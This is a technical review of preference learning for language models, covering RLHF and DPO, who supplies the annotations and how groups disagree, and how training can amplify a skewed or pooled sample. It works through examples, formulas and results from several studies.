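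The same weighting applies across prompts as across groups of people. Suppose a small model can learn to be brief or thorough but can't easily learn when each is appropriate. If 95% of the pairs are about recipes and favour brevity, the 5% about medicines will have little influence.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't represent every set of preferences. But it only has to fit the comparisons in the data, and large models often rank nearly all of those correctly. The compromise probably matters more for small models and short training runs. RLHF can have the same problem, because its reward model learns from the same frequency-weighted loss. The comparison with RLHF assumes the reward model has already learned accurate scores.

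Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, which can account for the part of the answer's score that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%), while AuxDPO raised it in both. AuxDPO therefore looks promising on unfamiliar prompts, but these results don't show that it worked by correcting the compromise.

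### More prompts or more judgements

A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgements can collect one on each of 10,000 prompts or five on each of 2,000. Labels are fairly cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost in its own project at $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair, so 10,000 judgements would cost $1,000 to $7,000.

Repeated judgements make each label more reliable and can reveal disagreement. If 70% of people prefer the better answer, a majority of five will pick it 84% of the time. But if the accurate answer is the longer one in all 2,000 pairs, repeated judgements can't show whether people prefer it for its accuracy or its length. That requires new pairs, including some in which the accurate answer isn't longer. In theory, then, adding varied pairs is a better way to avoid teaching the wrong rule than repeating judgements.

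In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of prompt variety from that of label quality.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) held the number of simulated judgements at 40,000 and varied which answers were compared. Reward models learned more from comparisons between answers to two different prompts than from the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the answers to each prompt were similar, which suggests that the difference between the two answers in a pair matters as well as the number of prompts. Human raters might find it harder than a simulated judge to compare answers to unrelated prompts.

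*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied the data used to test reward models rather than to train them. For a fixed number of comparisons, tests with more answers per prompt better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but the benefit faded quickly. The extra answers made no significant difference to predictions about PPO.

Choosing which pairs to label may matter as much as how many prompts they cover. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited number of labels improves the model more when they are used on pairs whose predicted scores are close, and in the early rounds of iterative training, though the labels in those experiments were simulated. This method can miss useful pairs when the model has learned a shortcut. A model that relies on length will predict a wide gap between a long wrong answer and a short right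 one, so the method will skip a pair that could correct the model.

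## Who supplies preference data, and how far groups disagree

A developer has to choose who compares the answers as well as which answers to compare. In the cooking example, twenty engineers made every judgement, and a model trained on their choices would suit few home cooks. Many real datasets also come from a small or unusual set of people. How much this matters depends on how differently other people would have chosen, and on whether the developer wants the model to follow those people's preferences.

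### Who judged the answers

InstructGPT, an early RLHF model that OpenAI described in 2022, learned from labellers chosen partly for their agreement with the company's researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what annotators contribute, collects the details. OpenAI compared applicants' labels with those of its researchers and tended to reject people who agreed less than 75% of the time. The researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts, and later answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences".

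Anthropic instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves when it collected its 2022 preference data, HH-RLHF. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The published data do not show who made which comparison, so outsiders cannot check whether a few workers' tastes dominate.

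Zhang, Milli and colleagues also describe the annotators of OpenAssistant, an open dataset mostly in English and Spanish, as unrepresentative. Researchers built two newer datasets to include a wider range of annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American censuses. Participants talked with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

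| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Both newer datasets still have gaps. Everyone in PRISM speaks English, and white, Western and educated people are overrepresented. Community Alignment covers only five countries, and 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators belong to the subsets that balance age, gender and ethnicity.

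In other datasets, such as UltraFeedback, a language model made the judgements, which can still match some people's preferences better than others'. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared several models' labels with those of different demographic groups. Within a dataset, the models generally agreed with the same groups, but those groups varied across datasets. A developer therefore can't tell whose preferences the labels resemble just from knowing that a model produced them.

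Much less is public about the data behind current commercial models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) remark in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* on how little developers reveal about the alignment process. The Anthropic system card mentioned earlier, for example, does not specify how much of the judging the company's crowd workers do. To estimate group shift, an outsider would need to know how many people judged the answers, where they live and how the company selected them. Knowing what share of the training comparisons came from these people, rather than from a model or from users' ratings, would also help.

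### Comparing groups on the same questions

Groups can appear to disagree because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking about aliens more often than women do. If GPT-4 is poor on that subject, men would give it lower ratings even if they judged answers exactly as women do. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and their topics varied somewhat by group. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A fair comparison therefore needs every group to use the same prompts, and preferably to rate the same answers.

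The largest study, HUMAINE, doesn't quite meet this standard. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. They sampled from 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, shown side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie.

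Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

The two models in each conversation received the same messages, but younger and older people may have asked about different subjects, so topic could explain part of the age effect. Ranks can also make small differences look large. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically distinguish many of the lower-ranked models from one another, and a few changed votes can move such a model several places.

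The same caution applies to PRISM, where Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa and a small Llama model fell seven among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, especially among the top ten models. Some of the regional shifts may therefore be due to chance.

A survey that accompanied Community Alignment used fixed prompts and answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues prepared 60 everyday prompts, each with three answers selected to express different values. An answer could be traditional, secular or balanced on one dimension, and could emphasise security ("survival"), self-expression or a balance of the two on another. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, chose among its three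 answers and a standard answer from a Llama model.

In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. The 21 language models in the study varied much less. When they answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the models match only 41% of people's preferences. That figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models, so the other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers.

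Some of the variation among people is also due to chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or about seven on each if they were evenly divided. If people chose at random among the three prepared answers, their individual scores on a scale from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The spread in the survey therefore overstates how much people's lasting values differ.

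In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) had different people judge the same material, on a narrower question about fairness. They showed participants pairs of often toxic comments that were nearly identical except that each mentioned a different group, such as a different religion. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and then guessed what the average American would say. Each of the 1,000 participants judged 20 pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair.

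The table gives odds ratios for accepting unequal treatment of the two comments. A ratio below 1 means the first group was less willing to accept it than the second, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Groups compared | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White and non-white people | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| People aged 38 or over and younger people | 0.85* | 1.27* |
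| Independents and Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans and Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| People with a high-school education and graduates | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| People without a high-school education and graduates | 0.56* | 0.46* |
| LGBTQ+ people and others | 0.94 | 1.25* |

Most of these differences are modest. If 30% of graduates accepted unequal treatment, the ratio of 0.79 would mean that 25% of people with a high-school education did, and the ratio of 0.56 would mean that 19% of those who hadn't finished high school did. Lerner and colleagues chose the 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier annotators most, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary comments.

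The paper's summary of its results claims more than this table supports. It reports significant gaps by race and LGBTQ+ identity, but these appear only in people's guesses about the average American. The text also says younger people were more likely to want equal treatment, but the odds ratio for people's own opinions indicates that older people were.

### Why small differences between groups can matter

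People often disagree even when they judge the same answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

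The most common reason for disagreement was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements examined from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Other disagreements concerned formatting, or arose because the prompt had more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. The study did not compare demographic groups, so some of these disagreements may follow group lines, but a preference for short answers is not limited to one age group or ethnicity.

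Demographics seem to explain only a small part of the variation between people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. About 23% wanted it to be warm, kind or supportive, and men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for this, after adjusting for other characteristics. This difference is substantial, but if half the participants were men, gender would account for only about 2% of the variation in who asked.

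*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found something similar when people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. That 8% doesn't separate differences between groups from differences between individuals within them.

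The make-up of the pool matters even when group membership explains little of the variation in individual choices. Suppose that 55% of younger people prefer answer A to answer B, while 45% of older people do. If the two groups are equally large, age explains 1% of the variation. But a large pool of younger people will produce a majority for A, and a large pool of older people will produce one for B. This happens because individual differences within each pool largely average out as it grows, while the difference between the two groups remains. Preference training can then make a model favor the majority's answer almost every time, even if the majority was narrow.

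To test how much the choice of judges affects everyone else, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of PRISM participants, had each sample choose its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited various populations. Samples of 10 people were more likely than samples of 100 to choose a model that other people rated poorly. In the American data, samples of only men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by samples drawn from everyone.

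Samples of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative samples of the same size did, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have had no reason to reject the all-white sample.

When American participants saw the most popular model's answer alongside answers from three other models, they chose it at most 45% of the time. A more representative pool of participants can improve the choice of a single model for everyone, but people will still prefer different models.

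Judges also cannot prefer an answer they are not shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models in the usual way. Only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tested whether the more varied answers made it easier to learn a particular set of values, such as traditional values. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer that better expressed those values, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary answers, the trained models beat the original models only slightly more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that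 the values became easier to learn, but because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, it doesn't show that people liked the resulting models better.

### Whether the differences are stable

The argument that a skewed pool is a defect assumes that groups prefer different answers, that these differences are stable enough to measure, and that the model ought to reflect them. The evidence above supports the first assumption for some groups and questions, though most of the differences are modest. The second is less certain, because people often give an opinion without having a settled one.

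In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions at different times gave almost unrelated answers. Political scientists call such responses non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data contain many non-attitudes, along with opinions that people form on the spot and might form differently if the wording changed.

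Individual raters are sometimes inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one person scored two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in phrasing. When prompts had equivalent meanings, 17% of pairs of ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points.

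Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency therefore seems to be more than random noise around a shared opinion, since removing such noise should have changed far fewer verdicts in one direction.

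The inconsistent annotators may have had real opinions. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may create part of the link between strictness and consistency. The 18.6% also comes from ratings of single prompts. Comparisons between two answers could be steadier, since a person's use of a rating scale can drift without changing which answer they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

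Individual inconsistency also doesn't necessarily hide differences between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that it isn't concentrated in one group. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another truly prefer the first of two answers, but people in both groups choose at random 30% of the time. The recorded figures would be 71% and 43%. The random choices shrink the gap from 40 points to 28, but it can still be measured with enough people.

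A harder problem arises when groups interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so retesting them wouldn't reveal the difference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a similar ambiguity in truthfulness, which 49% of PRISM's participants asked for. Some of them wanted the consensus of experts, while others wanted unpopular views that experts might reject. Clarifying the question may help more here than changing the mix of annotators.

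The second premise is therefore more plausible for a group's average preference on familiar topics than for one person's rating of an unfamiliar moral question. The best test would be to ask the same groups the same questions again several months later. The 18.6% result shows that even a perfectly representative pool can produce majorities that are easily reversed.

### Whose judgement the model should reflect

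Whether a model should reflect group differences depends on the role its annotators play, and so does the problem with a skewed pool of annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the people it affects, much as a legislature's does.

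| What annotators do | What is wrong with a skewed pool | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Nothing, if the annotators judge as the designers would | Annotators who agree more closely with the designers |
| Supply evidence about facts | It may lack relevant knowledge or experience | Experts, and people who would notice different harms |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | It gives a biased estimate of those views | A representative sample, or weights that correct the sample |
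| Hold authority | It has no standing to decide for the people it leaves out | A random, representative selection of those people |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this view, a labeller who disagrees with the researchers is mistaken, even if the public would agree with the labeller. Anthropic's 2022 project treated its crowd workers' judgments more like independent evidence, so its small number of workers is a more serious weakness.

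The defence that annotators merely extend the designers' judgement is weaker when developers want to please their users, as they often do, because they then have a reason to find out what those users prefer. Coyne accepts that designers in this case should choose annotators for their ability to judge as users would. The defence works better for matters that a company can reasonably decide for itself, such as whether its model has a formal or an excited tone.

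For factual questions, a representative sample can be the wrong goal. A pool that matches the population will contain few people who know whether two medicines are safe together, so a developer should overrepresent pharmacists for that question. But experts can miss harms they have never experienced, which is why Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators even when a question has a correct answer.

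Results from Lerner and colleagues suggest that annotators' guesses about other people's views also depend on who is in the pool. People aged 38 or over were less willing than younger people to accept unequal treatment of the comments, but more likely to believe that the average American would accept it. A developer who tries to save money by asking a few annotators what most people in a community find offensive could therefore still get skewed answers.

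Authority is the most demanding role for annotators. Coyne recommends it for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on a disputed election or refuse to answer, because the public has a claim to a say in them. An accurate estimate of public opinion may not be enough, since the annotators' standing comes from how the developer selected them. A company would also be inconsistent if it claimed public backing for its model while dismissing annotators who disagree with its staff.

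Whether to remove inconsistent annotators also depends on which of the three roles they have. If the question is factual, people who contradict themselves are poor witnesses, so a developer has good reason to give their answers less weight. If annotators hold authority, removing the inconsistent ones is closer to taking away the votes of people who change their minds. In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful on average, so excluding them would also make the resulting policy stricter.

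## How training turns a skewed sample into a strong preference

Suppose half of a cooking assistant's users own a kitchen scale and half do not. Scale owners choose a recipe in grams over the same recipe in cups 90% of the time. The other users choose cups 90% of the time, so the two versions are exactly tied across the whole population. But scale owners supplied 80% of the preference labels, perhaps because the company recruited its raters through a baking forum. The share of labels that favour grams is therefore

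$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If the reference policy writes recipes in grams and cups equally often, the ideal policy under DPO favors grams by odds of about 2.8 to 1 when beta is 1, and about 35,000 to 1 when beta is 0.1. At the smaller beta, almost no users will ever get a recipe in cups, even though users are evenly split between the two.

### A correct fit to the wrong population

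The model has fitted its data accurately, because 74% of the labels favour grams. As with the engineers' cooking comparisons, more labels from the same pool would not help. With two million labels, the estimate would typically be within 0.03 percentage points of 74%, but still 24 points from the users' 50%.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) rewrites the reward-model loss in a form that makes each group's influence visible. Apart from a constant, the loss is

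$$\sum_u \eta_u\, \mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_\phi)$$

where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the labels, $p_u$ is its true preference and $p_\phi$ is the model's prediction. In the recipe example, a prediction of 74% minimises this sum. The mismatch is then 0.08 for scale owners and 0.92 for everyone else, but the larger figure has only a quarter of the weight.

The skewed sample and the small beta have separate effects, and varying one at a time shows what each contributes.

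| Scale owners' share of labels | Labels favouring grams | Odds of grams, beta 1 | Odds of grams, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 58% | 1.4 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 80% | 74% | 2.8 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

When beta is 1, a skewed sample produces an equally skewed policy. A small beta turns even a slight skew into a strong preference. If the sample is representative, the odds stay even at either value.

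A small beta also magnifies random sampling error. If preferences are evenly split, a representative sample of 200 labels would typically differ from 50% by about 3.5 points, which is enough to produce odds of 4 to 1 at a beta of 0.1. Fitting this error is overfitting in the strict sense, and using 20,000 labels would reduce the typical odds to about 1.15 to 1.

All these figures describe the optimum. In practice, early stopping and a regularised reward model can make policies less extreme, while DPO can make them more extreme by fitting single labels.

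With the policy trained on the skewed sample at beta 1, scale owners get their preferred version 69% of the time and other users get theirs 31% of the time. At beta 0.1, the figures are 90% and 10%. Average satisfaction would not reveal the problem, because the average across all users is 50% in both cases, the same as a representative sample would have produced.

### Preference collapse

A policy can also neglect a minority when the sample is representative and the learned scores are exact. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards what the minority prefers. Their argument starts from the ideal RLHF policy. For two answers, A and B, its odds are

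$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The exponent produces the effect of beta shown in the table above. Xiao and colleagues focus on the other factor, the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes grams nine times as often as cups because most recipes in its earlier training data were metric. If users are evenly split between the two and the sample is representative, the second factor is 1, and the trained policy still writes grams nine times as often as cups at any value of beta. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance does not remove this bias.

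Reference policies are often very lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from language models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, the reference policy usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

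If so, the measurement is weaker evidence about neglected opinions than it seems. A model can express the same view in thousands of ways, so the relative odds of two particular texts don't show how often the model takes each side.

Their remedy is to look for a penalty whose optimum reproduces people's preferences exactly. They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function $R(\pi)$ and require the best policy to be

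$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

which for two answers is the Bradley-Terry probability. At the optimum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged. This condition gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

and solving it gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy gives every answer equal probability. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, training finds the best one, and the reward model is accurate.

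This matching regulariser damaged the smaller model's writing when used directly. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and an entropy term rewards a policy for spreading probability over those strings too. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to answers that the reference policy gives a reasonable probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

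This version reduced the mismatch between the policy's choices and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. However, Llama's answers more than doubled in length, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to encourage variety.

The matching regulariser cannot correct a skewed sample. When scale owners supply 80% of the labels, a policy that matches the reward model perfectly writes grams 74% of the time, even though the population is evenly divided. Matching is also the wrong aim for many prompts. If 10% of raters wrongly think two medicines are safe to take together, the model shouldn't agree with them 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want to use matching only where no single answer is correct.

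*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude, and traces this to the KL penalty doing two jobs. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps the policy close to the reference. Because one beta controls both, a developer who lowers it to let the model improve also reduces variety. The paper's method gives each job its own weight. With $\alpha$ as the weight on variety and $\beta$ as the weight on closeness to the reference, the ideal odds become

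$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the 74% preference leads to odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of 35,000 to 1. A reference policy that writes grams nine times as often as cups multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

### What pooled training does when it can't tell people apart

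The company could correct for its skewed sample if it had recorded who owned a scale. Preference datasets seldom include such details. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who judged the answers, which instructions they followed and what mood they were in.

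They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose the company has corrected its sample so that each group provides half of the labels, and it adds a recipe in ounces. Scale owners somewhat prefer grams to ounces and ounces to cups. The other users can't weigh anything, so they choose at random between grams and ounces.

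| Comparison | Scale owners | Other users | Everyone | Best single set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams over cups | 90% | 10% | 50% | 51.7% |
| Grams over ounces | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Cups over ounces | 25% | 90% | 57.5% | 59.2% |

Grams win 56% of their comparisons on average, cups 54% and ounces 40%. Grams therefore have the highest score, although they tie with cups when the two are compared directly. With beta at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the ideal policy writes grams about twice as often as cups. The choice of answers to compare favoured one group, even though the sample of people was perfectly representative.

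The other users could reverse this result by misreporting their preferences. If they always chose ounces over grams, cups would have the highest Borda count, and they would lose nothing because they can't use ounces or grams. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of Borda count.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, 80% of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the other 20%, the information may decide whether they can afford college. If reading about the grant lowers a wealthy student's benefit by 1 point and raises a poor student's by 100, including it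 adds 19.2 points per student on average. But most labels favour responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but groups with opposite tastes violate this condition.

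They also tested hidden context in real data. Half of the comparisons they used from HH-RLHF record which answer was more helpful, and half record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves has no input showing which question the raters answered. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe replies. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the unsafe answer 3.7% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness 52.4%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. These halves differ in the question raters answered, unlike the two groups in the recipe example, but the pooling works the same way.

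### When no single score fits

The last column of the table doesn't match the one before it, and a better-trained model wouldn't make it match. Score differences have to cancel around any three answers:

$$(r_{\text{grams}} - r_{\text{cups}}) + (r_{\text{cups}} - r_{\text{ounces}}) + (r_{\text{ounces}} - r_{\text{grams}}) = 0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each difference equals the log odds of the corresponding preference, so the log odds must also sum to zero, as they do within each group.

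| | Grams over cups | Cups over ounces | Ounces over grams | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale owners | 2.20 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Other users | −2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.21 |

Both groups fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pooled data doesn't, because pooling averages the groups' percentages, which is not the same as averaging their log odds.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this sum into a general measure of misfit called the triangle-curl. It is the squared sum of the log odds around a triangle of three random answers to a prompt, averaged over many triangles and prompts. It is zero exactly when some set of scores can reproduce all the preferences. This assumes that people are never unanimous about a pair, since the log odds would then be infinite.

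They then show that a larger network doesn't solve the problem. Part of the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest possible loss comes from the network's limited capacity, and part comes from the triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first part arbitrarily small but leaves the second unchanged. The proof that the second part sets a floor assumes that the scores are bounded and that preferences stay some distance from 0% and 100%. Gopalan and colleagues described a different compromise, in which a single set of scores existed but the policy was too limited to represent it.

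In the recipe example, the best scores have an average loss less than 0.001 above the minimum of about 0.68, so nobody would notice the misfit on a training curve. A small beta still turned this misfit into odds of 2 to 1.

The misfit is larger when majorities form a cycle. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores for this population are all equal, so they predict a tie in every comparison. It is unclear how common such cycles are in real preference data, and Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl to future work.

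### How much benefit users can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, as little as half the benefit that was possible.

Their model assumes that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own benefits. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6. The model also assumes unlimited comparisons from a representative sample of users, and a policy that can represent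 any distribution over the answers to a single prompt. The losses it predicts therefore don't depend on any skew in who supplies the data.

| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on departing from the reference | Worst-case distortion, with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\kappa/2$ | At least about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
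| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

These approximations hold for large $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the exact value for the best possible method is 2.34. Some loss is unavoidable because people who care enormously can't express this in a comparison. Suppose one of many possible recipes is gluten-free, and is worth 1 to the 19% of users who need it and nothing to the rest, who get 0.1 from any ordinary recipe. The minority nearly always chooses the gluten-free recipe over an ordinary one, while the majority chooses the ordinary one only 61% of the time because they have so little at stake. Every pair of recipes then splits users almost exactly 50-50, so the data can't be used to identify the gluten-free recipe, even though it provides more than twice the average benefit of the others.

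RLHF and DPO can do much worse when the comparisons concentrate on an answer that the policy can't easily give. The following example adapts a construction from Gölz and colleagues' proof, with three answers and $\kappa = 4.6$.

| Answer | Benefit to 95% of users | Benefit to 5% of users | Average benefit | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
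| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | |

If almost every comparison includes Z, Y scores higher than X because it beats Z slightly more often than X does. This does no harm if the policy can readily produce Z. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z and the KL limit is tight, the only options left are X and Y. The policy then learns to produce Y, which provides about a quarter of X's average benefit.

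The exponential bound depends on this mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do as badly when the compared answers come from the reference policy, as is standard. They also prove that if developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion has no limit. Part of the Olmo 3 data was built this way, by pairing a large model's answers with a small model's, though the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't predict the result for Olmo 3.

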